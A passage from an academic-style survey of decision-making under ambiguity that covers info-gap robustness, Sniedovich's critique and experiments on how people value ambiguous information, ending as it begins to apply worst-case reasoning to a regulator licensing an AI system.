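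Another study might leave the estimate at 0.05 but make large errors less plausible. To represent this, we can measure h in multiples of a typical error. If the typical error is 0.02, approval meets a requirement of 0 for errors up to 2.05 times that size. If the study halves the typical error to 0.01, approval meets the requirement for errors up to 4.09 times the typical size. Its robustness has doubled, although it still falls short of the requirement once the probability of danger exceeds 9.1%. The study's demand value depends on how much robustness she insists on. It is 2.25 if she wants to be safe against errors up to 2.05 times the typical size, 1.1 if she wants to be safe against errors up to the typical size, and 0 if she trusts the estimate completely.

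Ben-Haim calls one uncertainty model more informative than another if its set lies inside the other's at every h. Halving the scale of error makes a model more informative in this sense, and no option can lose robustness as a result, because the worst case in a subset is never worse than the worst case in the full set. Moving the estimate from 5% to 3% does not make the model more informative, because the new set lies partly outside the old one. For an error of 1 percentage point, the old set runs from 4% to 6% and the new one from 2% to 4%. The lower estimate helps approval but would hurt an option that pays off only if the technology is dangerous.

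Ben-Haim concludes that information is universally valuable only if it passes this test of inclusion. At h = 0 each set contains only its own estimate, so any study that changes the estimate fails the test, and few real studies leave the estimate exactly where it was. If the regulator's study halves the typical error but also raises her estimate above about 0.07, approval ends up less robust than before.

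His lecture notes include an engineering example. A beam of length L rests on supports at its two ends and fails if the bending moment, the turning force inside it, exceeds a critical value M. The expected load is zero, but the actual load per metre could be anything up to h at each point. The worst load is h along the whole beam, which produces a bending moment of hL²/8 in the middle, so the robustness is 8M/L².

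Now suppose the engineer learns that the possible load is greatest in the middle of the beam and falls to zero at the ends along a sine curve. The robustness rises by 23%, to π²M/L². If she learns instead that the load can vary along the beam only in certain waves, the longest of which fits n half-waves into the beam's length, the robustness is about n²π²M/L². This is nearly five times the original figure for n = 2 and eleven times for n = 3.

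The gain from knowing the waves should be interpreted with care because h limits different things in the two models. In the wave model it limits the combined size of the waves, while in the original model it limits the load at each point. The two limits match if there is only one wave, but the combined load from several waves can exceed h at some points. The 2001 paper on model updating stresses that models must be comparable before their robustness is compared.

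Robustness can also show when better data would make little difference. In the 2004 paper's test problem, a system's response is (a + b)ᵃ, and the only information is that past values of a fell between 0.1 and 0.5 and those of b between 0.2 and 0.7. If the user can accept prediction errors much larger than 28%, the tolerated error exceeds all the variation seen so far and the poor data do not matter, but the variation is a serious obstacle if the errors must be much smaller.

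### Valuing a study before the result is known

These calculations compare the situation before and after a study. Someone deciding whether to pay for the study doesn't know what it will find, and info-gap analysis gives her no probabilities for averaging over the possible results. According to Ben-Haim, demand value can be used to estimate in advance what the information might be worth. This is simple enough for the beam, because the engineer already knows which fact about the load she hopes to confirm, but it is harder if the study could either raise or lower an estimate.

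The gain in robustness is a poor measure of a study's value because it shows only whether the results favored approval. If a study raises the regulator's estimate from 0.05 to 0.07, approval loses 0.02 of robustness, so the study has negative value by this measure, even though it may have helped her avoid a bad decision.

She can avoid this problem by planning ahead and treating "test, then approve after a pass" as another option. With her usual test, the plan's expected utility is 6 − 36p, or 4.2 at her estimate. Its robustness is (4.2 − r)/36. The table compares the errors each option tolerates.

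| Requirement | Approve | Withhold | Test, and approve after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.061 |
| 0 | 0.041 | Any error | 0.117 |
| -10 | 0.132 | Any error | 0.394 |

If the regulator requires 2, the test lets her tolerate nearly three times as much error in her estimate. A Bayesian with p = 0.05 would place no value on the same test, but she values it because it protects her if her estimate is wrong. If she requires only 0, withholding meets that requirement however wrong her estimate is, so the test adds nothing, just as under maximin.

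Demand value expresses this protection as a price. The next table shows the highest payoff she can guarantee, with and without the test, for each level of error she wants to tolerate.

| Error she wants to tolerate | Guaranteed without the test | Guaranteed with the test | Most she would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 2.3 | 3.48 | 1.18 |
| 0.041 | 0 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
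| 0.08 | 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approval and the testing plan both lose value as danger becomes more likely, so the worst case is always the highest probability of danger she allows for. The last column therefore shows what a Bayesian would pay if he were sure of that probability. The price rises and then falls as the probability increases, and the method does not determine which row she should use.

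This approach also lets her allow for errors in the test itself. Suppose the share of dangerous systems that pass could differ from 30% by as much as p differs from 5%. At a requirement of 2, the testing plan then tolerates an error of 0.048 instead of 0.061, which is still twice what approval tolerates. *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) addresses the same problem outside info-gap theory, for people who only partly know the process that generates their signals.

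However, the requirement has to apply to the plan as a whole. If the technology fails the test, her estimate rises to 8.4%, which makes approval worth about 0.7 and withholding 0. Both are below the required 2, so both have zero robustness and the method gives her no basis for choosing between them. She has to either keep to her plan or lower her requirement.

Some evidence is useful because it contradicts an estimate, and Ben-Haim tries to account for this in *Evidence and uncertainty*. In his example, someone divides a budget among five uses and needs a total benefit of at least 6. The standard budget tolerates an error of 0.5, a budget 20% larger tolerates 0.8, and one 20% smaller tolerates none. But a surprisingly poor result would teach her the most, and the smallest budget needs the least error to make one possible. More protection against failure therefore always means less openness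 to surprise, and she has to balance the two each time she chooses what evidence to seek.

This conflict is less of a discovery than it seems, because he uses one formula for both quantities and counts a high value as good for the first and bad for the second. He also gives no rate for trading one against the other. A Bayesian would get that rate by working out what she would do differently after the surprise.

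### Sniedovich's criticism

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has campaigned since 2006 against the spread of info-gap analysis in Australia, and calls it "voodoo decision theory". Sniedovich (2022) argues in *Review 2-2022* that info-gap robustness is a form of maximin and a reinvention of the "radius of stability", a measure dating from around 1962 of how far a system can move from its normal state before it breaks down.

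A simple game shows why. The regulator names an error h, and an opponent then picks any p within h of her estimate. She scores h if her option still meets the requirement at that p and 0 if it doesn't. The highest score she can guarantee is the option's robustness.

Ben-Haim rejects the comparison. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) quotes him as writing that "Info-gap theory is not a worst-case analysis." One of his reasons is that the sets grow without limit, so the analyst never has to name a worst case. Another is that maximin maximizes the guaranteed payoff, whereas his method fixes an acceptable payoff and maximizes the tolerance of error.

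Sniedovich is right that info-gap analysis is a form of maximin. Every price in the last table is what someone following maxmin expected utility would pay if her credal set were the range of probabilities within that error. The reply that the sets are unlimited doesn't work in the regulator's case, because a probability cannot be higher than 1. Ben-Haim accepts in a footnote that sets of probabilities are bounded, but says the bound comes from the definition of probability, not from knowledge of the event. Still, being a form of maximin is not a fault in itself. A regulator may know what payoff she needs without knowing how wide her credal set should be, and a robustness curve shows her the results for every width.

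Sniedovich's other, more damaging objection is that the method is local. It examines only the area around the estimate and stops at the first failure, yet Ben-Haim recommends it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be badly wrong. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, from Sniedovich's campaign, compares this to feeding a rumour into a model and calling the output a robust decision.

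For example, suppose the regulator has no test but could fund defences that cost 5 if the technology is safe and gain 50 if it is dangerous. She requires a payoff of at least 1. Approval meets this requirement if p is at most 8.2%, and the defences meet it if p is at least 10.9%. With an estimate of 5%, approval has a robustness of 0.032 and the defences have none, so she approves. But the defences meet her requirement for 89% of the possible values of p, and approval for only 8%. If the estimate is a wild guess, it is hard to see why her choice should depend on the values close to it.

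Sniedovich proposes examining the whole range of possibilities, or a large sample of it. This would reveal the problem but not settle the choice, because comparing 89% with 8% favours the defences only if equal-sized parts of the range deserve equal weight. The regulator has no more reason to believe that than to believe her estimate.

The objection also affects the value of information. A rumour that lowered the estimate to 0.03 would add as much robustness as a careful study with the same result. The regulator has to judge for herself how far each piece of evidence should move the estimate or reduce the scale of error, whereas someone with a prior could use Bayes' rule.

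### Does robustness track the probability of success?

Ben-Haim's strongest defence is a group of results he calls proxy theorems. They give conditions under which a more robust option is also more likely to meet the requirement, so a person can maximise her probability of success without knowing any probabilities. He proves one for linear models in which the outcome must stay on one side of a limit.

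The licensing decision shows how this can work. At a requirement of 2, approval succeeds if p is at most 7.3%, and the testing plan succeeds if p is at most 11.1%. The testing plan succeeds whenever approval does, so it is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities of different values of p. Sniedovich's objection doesn't affect this comparison, which holds however poor the estimate of 5% is.

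The theorem does not extend to the choice between approval and defences, because approval fails if the true probability is too high and defences fail if it is too low. Approval is more likely to succeed if the true probability is as likely to be below 5% as above it. If estimates like hers usually turn out to be much too low, the defences may be more likely to succeed, even though their robustness is 0. Even in the linear models, the theorem depends on what Ben-Haim calls standardisation, which roughly means that errors follow the same distribution for every option once they are measured on a common scale. Under severe uncertainty, this assumption about how errors are spread around the estimate may be as hard to justify as a probability.

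Ben-Haim also shows that robustness is not usually a proxy for success when a target has both an upper and a lower limit, as when a central bank must keep inflation within a band. Suppose one policy stays on target for any shock between -2 and +10, and another for any shock between -3 and +3. The second is more robust because it tolerates shocks of up to 3 in either direction, while the first tolerates only 2. But if all shocks between -10 and +10 are equally likely, the first policy succeeds 60% of the time and the second 30%. He takes this as a reason for policymakers to prefer one-sided targets, though a central bank that must avoid both high inflation and deflation may not have that choice.

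## A laboratory test of information that should widen beliefs

Experiments can test whether people value information as any of these rules imply. If an observation causes dilation, a person who goes by the worst case and chooses step by step should value a bet less after the observation, whatever it shows. This prediction is one of the oddest, but also one of the easier ones to test.

In *Ambiguous information and dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023) tested this with a bet at known odds and a message that might be false. The details and figures below come from the working paper of the same name (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019), which has the same main finding.

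### A message that may be false

An urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A computer draws one, and a subject wins $20 if she bets on the right colour. Before she bets, she sees a message giving the ball's colour as red or black. The computer has also drawn a chip from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, and the message is true if the chip is one colour and false if it is the other. She does not know how many chips of each colour are in the bag.

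This is White's coin puzzle again, with a ball in place of the fair coin and a chip in place of the mystery coin. Let t be the probability that the message is true. The probability of red is t after the message "red" and 1 − t after the message "black". If the subject thinks t could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, either message widens her probability of red from exactly 1/2 to the range 0.2–0.8. The range for black is the same, so changing colours doesn't help.

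A risk-neutral subject values the bet at $10 before the message. Afterwards, she should value it at $4 if she is ambiguity-averse and goes by the worst case, or at $16 if she is ambiguity-seeking and goes by the best case. Maximum-likelihood updating predicts the same values, because each message has probability 1/2 whatever t is, so she has no reason to discard any distribution after either message. The smooth model also predicts that an ambiguity-averse subject will value the bet less after the message, but by a smaller amount.

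The theory also suggests how much less a subject should value a bet on the known urn after the message. The bet now depends on the unknown bag just as a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn depends on that urn. If she feels the same about the bag and Ellsberg's urn, her valuation should fall by as much as it would if the known urn were replaced with an unknown one.

### What the subjects did

Ninety-one Princeton undergraduates took part in February 2019. Each answered three questions about an urn with known contents and three about an urn with unknown contents. The first question in each set asked what a bet was worth without a message, and the second asked what it was worth after one. The third asked whether the subject wanted a message if receiving it changed the prize, by amounts ranging from a $5 cut to a $5 increase. To value a bet, subjects went down a list of sure amounts from $0 to $20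 and marked where they would switch from the bet to the money. One question, picked at random, counted for payment. Subjects earned about $35 on average, including $25 for taking part and finishing.

Shishkin and Ortoleva left out two subjects who repeatedly gave answers that made no sense, such as preferring a bet on $20 to a certain $20. They sorted the other 89 by comparing how much each would accept for a bet on the known urn and for a bet on the unknown one. The median ambiguity-averse subject valued the bet on the unknown urn $2.50 less. The table shows how subjects responded to messages about the known urn.

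| | Averse (35) | Neutral (37) | Seeking (17) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median change in the bet's value | $0 | $0 | +$1 |
| Mean change | -$0.56 | +$0.60 | +$2.20 |
| Valued the bet less | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Did not change | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Valued the bet more | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Put a negative value on the message | 37% | 43% | 18% |

The averse subjects' median change was zero, whereas it would have been about -$2.50 if they had disliked the bag as much as the unknown urn. The more averse subjects also didn't mark the bet down more, once Shishkin and Ortoleva excluded two outliers who had valued an even chance of $20 at $18.50.

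The last row fits the theory just as poorly. An averse subject with a range of 0.2–0.8 should refuse the message even if it adds $5 to the prize, because the bet would then be worth only 0.2 × $25 = $5, compared with $10 without the message. Yet about half of the averse subjects valued the message at roughly zero, and they were no more likely to dislike it than neutral subjects, who have no ambiguity to avoid. Some people may simply find such messages a nuisance.

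Careless answers could distort these results, because the first answer about the known urn both helps to classify the subject and serves as the baseline for measuring her change. Someone who overstates it will look ambiguity-averse and then seem to value the bet less after the message, while someone who understates it will look ambiguity-seeking and seem to value the bet more. Shishkin and Ortoleva acknowledge both effects. Since both push the data towards the theory, they make the absence of a fall among ambiguity-averse subjects more convincing and the rise among ambiguity-seeking subjects less convincing, especially with only 17 subjects in the latter group.

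With the unknown urn, 34% of ambiguity-averse subjects valued the bet more after a message and 17% valued it less, while 59% of ambiguity-seeking subjects valued it less. Theory makes no general prediction for this case. If a subject puts the probability of red and the probability of a true message each at 0.4–0.6, and treats the urn and the bag as unrelated, a message widens her range for red to about 0.31–0.69. But if she suspects that an urn with more red balls tends to come with a bag less likely to give a true message, the message "red" can narrow her range to exactly 1/2. The design gave her no reason to suspect this.

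Shishkin and Ortoleva cite these reactions as evidence that subjects were not just ignoring the messages. But carelessness alone could produce this pattern, because a subject who understates her first answer about the unknown urn will look averse and then seem to raise her value.

### Which theories fit

If people choose step by step, the result for averse subjects is evidence against combining worst-case choice with either prior-by-prior or maximum-likelihood updating. It isn't evidence against worst-case choice itself, because people may instead plan ahead. Someone who plans ahead compares whole plans, and three of them matter here.

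| Plan | Probability of winning | Lowest, if t is 0.2–0.8 | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on red whatever the message | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bet on the colour in the message | t | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bet on the other colour | 1 − t | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An averse planner ignores the message and still values the bet at $10, while a seeking planner uses it and values the bet at $16. Planning ahead would therefore explain both groups, as would Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rules, which protect the plan. Shishkin and Ortoleva also think their results strongly support Gul and Pesendorfer's proxy updating, although its exact formula does not cover this experiment.

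They also suggest a simpler explanation, that people first decide whether a message is worth processing and update only if it is. Subjects had to click on the colour in the message, and it stayed on the screen, but they didn't have to draw conclusions from it. If this is right, Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation describes these subjects better than the theories in which people can't help updating. If the regulator with a 5% probability of danger behaved like these subjects, she would see the indicator light, ignore it and approve, so the light would be worth 0 to her instead of -4.5.

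None of these accounts explains why only 18% of ambiguity-seeking subjects put a positive value on the message, even though most of them valued the bet more after receiving one. They may not have foreseen how they would react.

The setting limits how far the results generalize. A student can dismiss a puzzling message about a $20 bet more easily than a patient can dismiss a puzzling scan. Real sources also have reputations, whereas subjects knew nothing about the bag. Most of the questions were about the value of bets after a message had arrived, and only one in each set was about the message itself. Direct choices may turn out differently. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) describes an experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which people preferred a bet to which a dilating signal was irrelevant, even though the alternative paid slightly more in every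 case. They also preferred not to receive the signal when given that choice.

### Signals that are hard to interpret

Larry Epstein, the critic of the smooth model, and Yoram Halevy studied signals that are known to be informative, but to an unknown degree. In their experiment, reported in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (2023), an urn held either nine red balls and one black or one red and nine black, with equal chances. Subjects bet on a colour for a $20 prize and stated the known chance of winning that they would find as attractive as the bet.

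They then stated this chance twice more, once supposing a ball drawn from a second urn was red and once supposing it was black. The second urn had the same contents as the first plus some extra balls, half red and half black. The control group knew there were five extra balls of each colour. The other group knew only that there were either none or 45 of each. Drawing a red ball from the second urn raises the probability of red in the first urn from 50% to 82% if there are no extra balls, but only to 53% if there are 45 of each.

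Because the set-up is symmetric between the colours, Bayes' rule requires a subject's stated chance before the signal to equal the average of her chances after a red ball and after a black one. A worst-case bettor on red violates this. After a red ball she assumes the signal is weak and says 53%, and after a black ball she assumes it is strong and says 18%, for an average of about 36%. A red ball is evidence for red however many balls went in, and drawing one raises her value for a bet on red, so this is not dilation. Epstein and Halevy chose this test partly because dilation would be too strict a standard for aversion to unclear signals.

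The researchers recruited 154 people in Toronto in 2018 and analysed 129, leaving out those whose answers suggested confusion. In the control group, 50% came within 2.5 percentage points of the Bayesian average, compared with 32% in the group with the unclear signal, a difference that was significant at the 5% level. The average fell too low, as the worst-case bettor's would, for 12 of the 60 people in the control group (20%) and 22 of the 69 in the other group (32%). That difference by itself could be due to chance.

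Half of the control group also failed the test, so much of the difficulty lies in ordinary updating. Subjects who treated the first urn, with its two equally likely mixes, as a plain 50% chance passed the test with the unclear signal more often (16 of 32) than the other subjects did (6 of 37).

### Guessing a hidden number

Kellner and colleagues gave 119 people in Mannheim and Düsseldorf a task in which a cautious person's best plan differs from her later choice. A computer picks a number between 0 and 100, all equally likely, and the subject loses money in proportion to the error in her guess. A star means that the number is below 50, and a tick or a hash means that it is 50 or more. Either the tick or the hash stands for numbers from 50 up to a known threshold c, and the other stands for numbers from c upwards. A ball drawn from an urn determines which is which. In the ambiguous version,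 nobody knows the urn's mix of balls.

Suppose c is 96 and the subject sees a tick. If she thinks the two meanings equally likely, she should guess 75. The expected error of that guess is 23 if the tick means "96 or more" and 11.6 if it means "50 to 96". If she instead updates prior by prior and minimizes her worst-case expected error, she guesses 83.9, which makes the expected error 14.1 under either meaning. With c at 54, the same reasoning gives 66.1.

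If she had planned ahead, she would have chosen 75 for both symbols. When the number is 50 or more, that plan has an expected error of 12.5 whatever the urn contains, compared with 14.1 for always guessing 83.9. Guesses that follow the threshold are therefore evidence against planning ahead.

The main analysis covers the 48% of subjects who did well on simpler updating tasks, and it allows for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards any number shown. When ambiguity-averse subjects faced an urn with an unknown mix, each extra point on the threshold raised their guess by 0.126, with a standard error of 0.061. Worst-case reasoning predicts an average increase of about 0.42 per point between the lowest and highest thresholds. When the urn had a known 50–50 mix, the increase was 0.096, with a standard error of 0.078. Kellner and colleagues find a significant effect only for the unknown mix, but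 the two estimates are too close to show that ambiguity caused the difference. For ambiguity-neutral subjects facing an unknown mix, the estimate was 0.015, with a standard error of 0.248, based on only 30 guesses.

In all three experiments, many people do not update as a Bayesian would, but the results differ on whether cautious people act on unclear news. Kellner and colleagues suggest that people ignore a signal only if it has no value in advance. The Princeton message had no such value for a cautious person, whereas every message in their own task shows whether the number is above 50. This could be right, but it assumes that people use either all of a message or none of it. A subject could use the fact that the number is at least 50 and ignore whether the symbol is a tick or a hash, which would bring her back to 75. Some of the averse subjects may have done this, which would help to explain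 why the effect is less than a third of the predicted size.

### A later test in Japan

Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, ran a related test in which the bet itself was on a draw from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. The news was the colour of an earlier ball, drawn from the same urn and put back. In the first of two experiments, 66 students at Keiai University priced a bet worth 1,500 yen, first with no news and then supposing that the earlier ball had been blue or white. Wada and Kato's model predicts that news of either colour will lower the bet's value for ambiguity-averse people and raise it for ambiguity-seeking people. They found the opposite tendency, both in this experiment and in a second with 41 subjects and real draws.

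The test is less direct than the Princeton one. A blue ball is ordinary evidence that the urn holds more blue, so a cautious person who bets on blue has good reason to value the bet more after seeing one. But after the first draw in the second experiment, 16 of the 41 subjects said the opposite colour was now more likely.

The reversal may also be an artefact. The price without news again serves both to classify the subject and as the baseline, and this time careless answers push the results away from the theory. The second experiment allows one comparison that avoids this problem. Wada and Kato found no relation, in either direction, between a subject's initial attitude to ambiguity and the change in her price from the first draw to the second. However, nine subjects said after the second draw that seeing the colour had made prediction harder, up from one after the first. Wada and Kato read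 this as an indirect sign of dilation, but it could equally be because the second draw contradicted a guess based on the first.

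## What people pay to resolve ambiguity

In the experiments with doubtful messages, subjects mostly priced bets after receiving the message. Economists have rarely measured what people would pay for information in advance when the odds are unknown. Snow predicted that people who are more averse to ambiguity would pay more to resolve it. Bricet (2018), in *The price for instrumentally valuable information*, called experimental evidence on this "clearly missing" and proposed a way to collect it.

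### Pricing a sample from a bag

In Bricet's design, subjects bet on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag of 100 blue and red balls. They get €15 if they are right and €5 if they are wrong. There are three bags.

- The known bag holds 50 balls of each colour.
- For the compound-risk bag, someone draws a chip from a set numbered 0 to 100. The chip gives the number of balls of one colour, and a coin toss decides which colour.
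- The ambiguous bag works the same way, except that another 99 chips, whose numbers nobody reveals, go in with the original 101.

For the last two bags, subjects price the bet without information and then with samples of 1, 5, 20, 50 and 200 draws. As at Princeton, they price each bet with a list of sure amounts, here from €5.50 to €14.50 in steps of €1. The value of a sample is how much it raises the bet's price. Before seeing a sample, subjects state how many blue draws would make them bet on blue, and they cannot change their minds later, so the design measures what a sample is worth to someone who plans ahead.

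Bricet avoided asking people directly what they would pay because she thought the question was confusing. She also distrusted the method Attanasi and Montesano proposed in 2012, in which people name a price and a random draw determines whether they buy.

The paper is only a proposal, with no subjects or prices. But the price a risk-neutral Bayesian would pay for samples from the compound-risk bag is easy to calculate.

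| Draws in the sample | Chance of winning | Value of the bet | Value of the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | €10.00 | – |
| 1 | 67.0% | €11.70 | €1.70 |
| 5 | 71.7% | €12.17 | €2.17 |
| 20 | 74.1% | €12.41 | €2.41 |
| 50 | 74.8% | €12.48 | €2.48 |
| 200 | 75.1% | €12.51 | €2.51 |

A single draw provides two thirds of the value of 200 draws. Bricet's main hypothesis is that the value of a sample rises with its size, but a list with €1 steps is too coarse to show the increase. The Bayesian would switch between €11.50 and €12.50 for every sample from 1 to 50 draws, so the experimenter would record €12 for all of them.

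The coin toss causes a more serious problem. Bricet added it so that neither colour would be favoured, but it also makes the chance of blue in the ambiguous bag exactly 1/2, whatever numbers are on the hidden chips. Before any sample, anybody who calculates this chance will find that bag no more ambiguous than the known one. The hidden chips only affect how useful a sample will be. If they are all marked 50, for example, a sample from a bag whose contents they determine is useless. A planner who assumes the worst case would therefore pay €0.86 for one draw, about half what the Bayesian would pay.

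Without the coin toss, the chance of blue could be as low as 25%, and the same planner would value the bet at only €7.53 before the draw. She would pay €3.33 for the information, nearly twice what the Bayesian would pay. Bricet also expected the value of information to rise with ambiguity aversion, but her coin toss reverses that prediction for people who can work out the odds.

### Fifty cents for not knowing a colour

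*A Test of Information Aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2020) measured the value people place on information that should make an ambiguity-averse person worse off. The experiment had 115 subjects in Heidelberg. Two urns, U and K, each held 21 balls: five green balls numbered 1, five blue balls numbered 2, and eleven that were either green and numbered 3 or blue and numbered 4, in an unknown mix.

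Subjects could bet that a ball from Urn U had a low number (1 or 2) or a high one (3 or 4). A winning bet paid €10 and a losing one €4. The high bet wins on 11 of the 21 balls whatever the mix, a known chance of 52%. They then made the same choice for Urn K, after the experimenters drew a ball and announced its colour but not its number. Bets on Urn K paid 50 cents more, win or lose. Finally, subjects chose which of their two bets to keep.

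Suppose the ball from Urn K is green. Its number then has anywhere from a 0 to 69% chance of being high, and from a 31% to 100% chance of being low. A blue ball gives the same ranges, so the colour works like the regulator's indicator light. A Bayesian who thinks green and blue equally likely among the eleven balls still gives the high bet a 52% chance of winning, and takes the 50-cent bonus. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility and treats every mix as possible can count on only a 31% chance, which makes the bet €1.27 worse before the bonus. If she is sure that between four and seven of the eleven balls are green, the bet is only €0.48 worse before the bonus, and she slightly prefers Urn K.

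Seventy-one subjects, or 62%, kept the bet on Urn U and gave up the 50 cents. Two further questions sorted subjects by their attitude to ambiguity.

| Attitude to ambiguity | Subjects | Gave up the 50 cents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averse | 39 | 77% |
| Neutral | 68 | 54% |
| Seeking | 8 | 50% |

Kops and Pasichnichenko take the link with ambiguity aversion as a sign that subjects were not confused or choosing at random. That is fair for the averse group, but neutral subjects had no reason to give up money, and their 54% is close to what random choice would produce. Two questions also classify subjects only roughly, so some of those labelled neutral may have been averse. The gap of 23 percentage points between the averse and neutral groups is better evidence for the theory than the headline figure of 62%.

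It is also debatable whether these subjects were avoiding information. They already knew the colour of the ball from Urn K when they chose, so they could not avoid learning it by keeping Urn U. They were choosing between a bet with known odds and a slightly better-paid bet with unknown odds, much as Ellsberg's subjects did. Someone who preferred Urn U at that point could still have agreed beforehand to hear the colour, planning to ignore it. Kellner and colleagues report that subjects in a version of this experiment also preferred not to receive the signal when given the choice, which partly answers the objection.

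The published version, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (2023), again finds a link with ambiguity aversion, and finds that information has negative value when it makes hedging impossible. The high bet on Urn U is such a hedge, because one fewer green 3 always means one more blue 4. Once the colour is known, only one of those numbers can win. The article also reports that a dislike of complexity cannot explain the results.

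### News that arrives after the choice

Subjects in Bricet's design could use a sample to choose a better bet. News that arrives after someone has chosen cannot improve the choice, so under expected utility it is worth 0. Anyone who pays to get or avoid it must care about the news itself.

Zarate-Pina (2021), in *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity*, ran an online experiment with 121 students in London, 60 with known odds and 61 with unknown odds. They chose between lottery tickets with a £15 prize that differed only in when they would learn the result: at once, after 30 minutes, or in two steps. In the two-step version, they first learned whether the final ball would come from the numbers above or below a threshold, then learned the rest half an hour later. Everyone had to stay for the 30 minutes whichever ticket they chose. To identify strict preferences, Zarate-Pina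 raised the prize on one ticket to £15.50 and looked for people who still chose the other.

Between 70% and 85% preferred an early result to a late one, but only 11% to 27% showed a strict preference, compared with 32% to 61% when the choice was between an early result and one in two steps. These shares are minimums, since a strict preference might be worth less than the extra 50 pence. The test also cost subjects much less at low odds, because they gave up the 50 pence only if they won. The average cost was 5 pence with a 10% chance of winning and 45 pence with a 90% chance.

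With known odds, the share of people who preferred to learn the full result early, rather than in two steps with partial news first, hardly depended on the chance of winning. With unknown odds, most people preferred the two steps on the tickets least likely to win, and only about a third preferred the early result. That share rose to about 80% on the tickets most likely to win.

The lotteries themselves may explain much of this. In the version with unknown odds, the urn held one ball for each number from 1 to 100 and another 100 balls with unknown numbers. The table gives the resulting range of winning chances for three of the lotteries, before and after the partial news.

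| Winning numbers out of 100 | Before the news | After "below the threshold" | After "above the threshold" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5%–55% | 4%–77% | 3%–64% |
| 50 | 25%–75% | 17%–86% | 17%–81% |
| 90 | 45%–95% | 31%–96% | 28%–98% |

The news always widens the range, so someone who judges by the worst case should always avoid it. Only 3 of the 61 subjects always did. The range widens mostly upwards with ten winning numbers and mostly downwards with ninety. Someone who judges by the middle of the range would therefore like the news in the first row, where the middle rises from 30% to 34% or 40%. She would dislike it in the last row, where the middle falls from 70% to about 63%, and would hardly care in between.

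Zarate-Pina suggests instead that people are optimistic about the urn when winning is unlikely and pessimistic when it is likely. The two explanations are hard to tell apart here. A subject's aversion to ambiguity in a separate test did not predict whether she avoided the partial news, which is also a problem for both explanations.

### Too much for some information, too little for other

People sometimes pay more for information than a Bayesian would, and sometimes less. Bricet reports that Eliaz and Schotter (2010) offered subjects information for a fee of $0.50, $2 or $4 and found that they would pay for it even though it would not affect their decision. The usual explanation is that people want to feel confident in a choice they have already made. In field experiments, Hoffman (2016) found that people bought too little information because they were overconfident about what they knew.

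Ambuehl and Li (2018), according to Bricet, found that people respond too weakly when information becomes more accurate but strongly prefer information that removes all doubt. The same person could therefore pay too much for weak evidence and too little for evidence that is good but not perfect.

People may even pay for information that harms them. In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006), subjects predicted how well uninformed people would do at a task. Knowing more makes this harder, because it is difficult to imagine not knowing. Yet in the first of three experiments, most subjects chose to hire informed agents and earned less as a result.

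When the odds are unknown, the evidence suggests that people pay too little for information. Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013) found that subjects preferred an urn with known odds to an ambiguous one they could have learned about, even when learning would have removed all the ambiguity. Someone who learns the contents of a two-coloured urn before she bets can back the more common colour and win at least half the time, so she has no reason to prefer a known 50–50 urn, however cautious she is. Trautmann and Zeckhauser call this neglect, suggesting that people overlook the chance to learn rather than reject it.

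A second experiment by Bricet shows that some people prefer larger samples even beyond their use as evidence. In *Precise versus imprecise datasets* (Bricet, 2018), subjects chose between bags described by 100 past draws and bags described by 10, with almost the same share of blue in both. In one pair, the samples had 49 blue out of 100 and 5 blue out of 10. About two thirds of the answers that met a basic consistency condition fitted expected utility. Of the rest, two thirds favoured the larger sample and one third the smaller. Subjects who consistently favoured the larger sample sometimes accepted a share of the winning colour that was one percentage point lower to get it.

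### Whether the ambiguity-averse pay more

Snow's prediction is about information that reduces ambiguity, whereas learning the colour of the ball creates it. The prediction therefore need not conflict with the Heidelberg results, where the ambiguity-averse were the most willing to give up money. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko likewise find in theory that partial information can have a negative value, depending on a person's attitude to ambiguity.

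Both predictions could hold for the same urn. Suppose the experimenters had offered to reveal the mix of the 11 balls instead of the colour of the ball they drew. Before the colour is known, learning the mix is worth nothing to anyone, because the high bet wins on 11 balls whatever the mix. After the colour is known, a Bayesian who thinks every mix equally likely would pay €0.71 to learn the mix. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility and considers every mix possible would pay about €1.13, because her guaranteed chance of winning would rise from 31% to 50%. So the person who would give up the most to avoid learning the colour would also pay the most to learn the mix once the colour was known. The 2020 experiment did not measure what people would pay to learn the mix, so it did not test Snow's prediction.

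The Heidelberg results conflict more directly with those from Princeton, where averse subjects were no more likely than neutral ones to dislike a message that might be false. One likely reason is that the Heidelberg subjects were told a colour that was certain to be correct, which they could not dismiss as easily as a message of unknown reliability. This fits the 2023 article's finding that its results do not recur when the reliability of the information is ambiguous. Another possible reason is that the Princeton subjects had to say whether they wanted a message, while the Heidelberg subjects only had to choose between two bets, one with known odds and one without.

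## Worst-case AI policy and the value of forecasts

Subjects in these experiments who assumed the worst gave up a few euros at most. Some lawyers and AI developers favour similar caution about advanced AI, where a mistake could kill thousands of people. A regulator who acts on the highest probability of danger she finds credible would pay nothing for many forecasts, including some fairly good ones.

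### The price of a forecast

Suppose the technology in the licensing decision is an AI system, and the regulator finds every probability of danger from 1% to 30% credible. Under maxmin expected utility, she judges approval by its expected utility at 30%, which is -23, so she withholds approval and gets a utility of 0.

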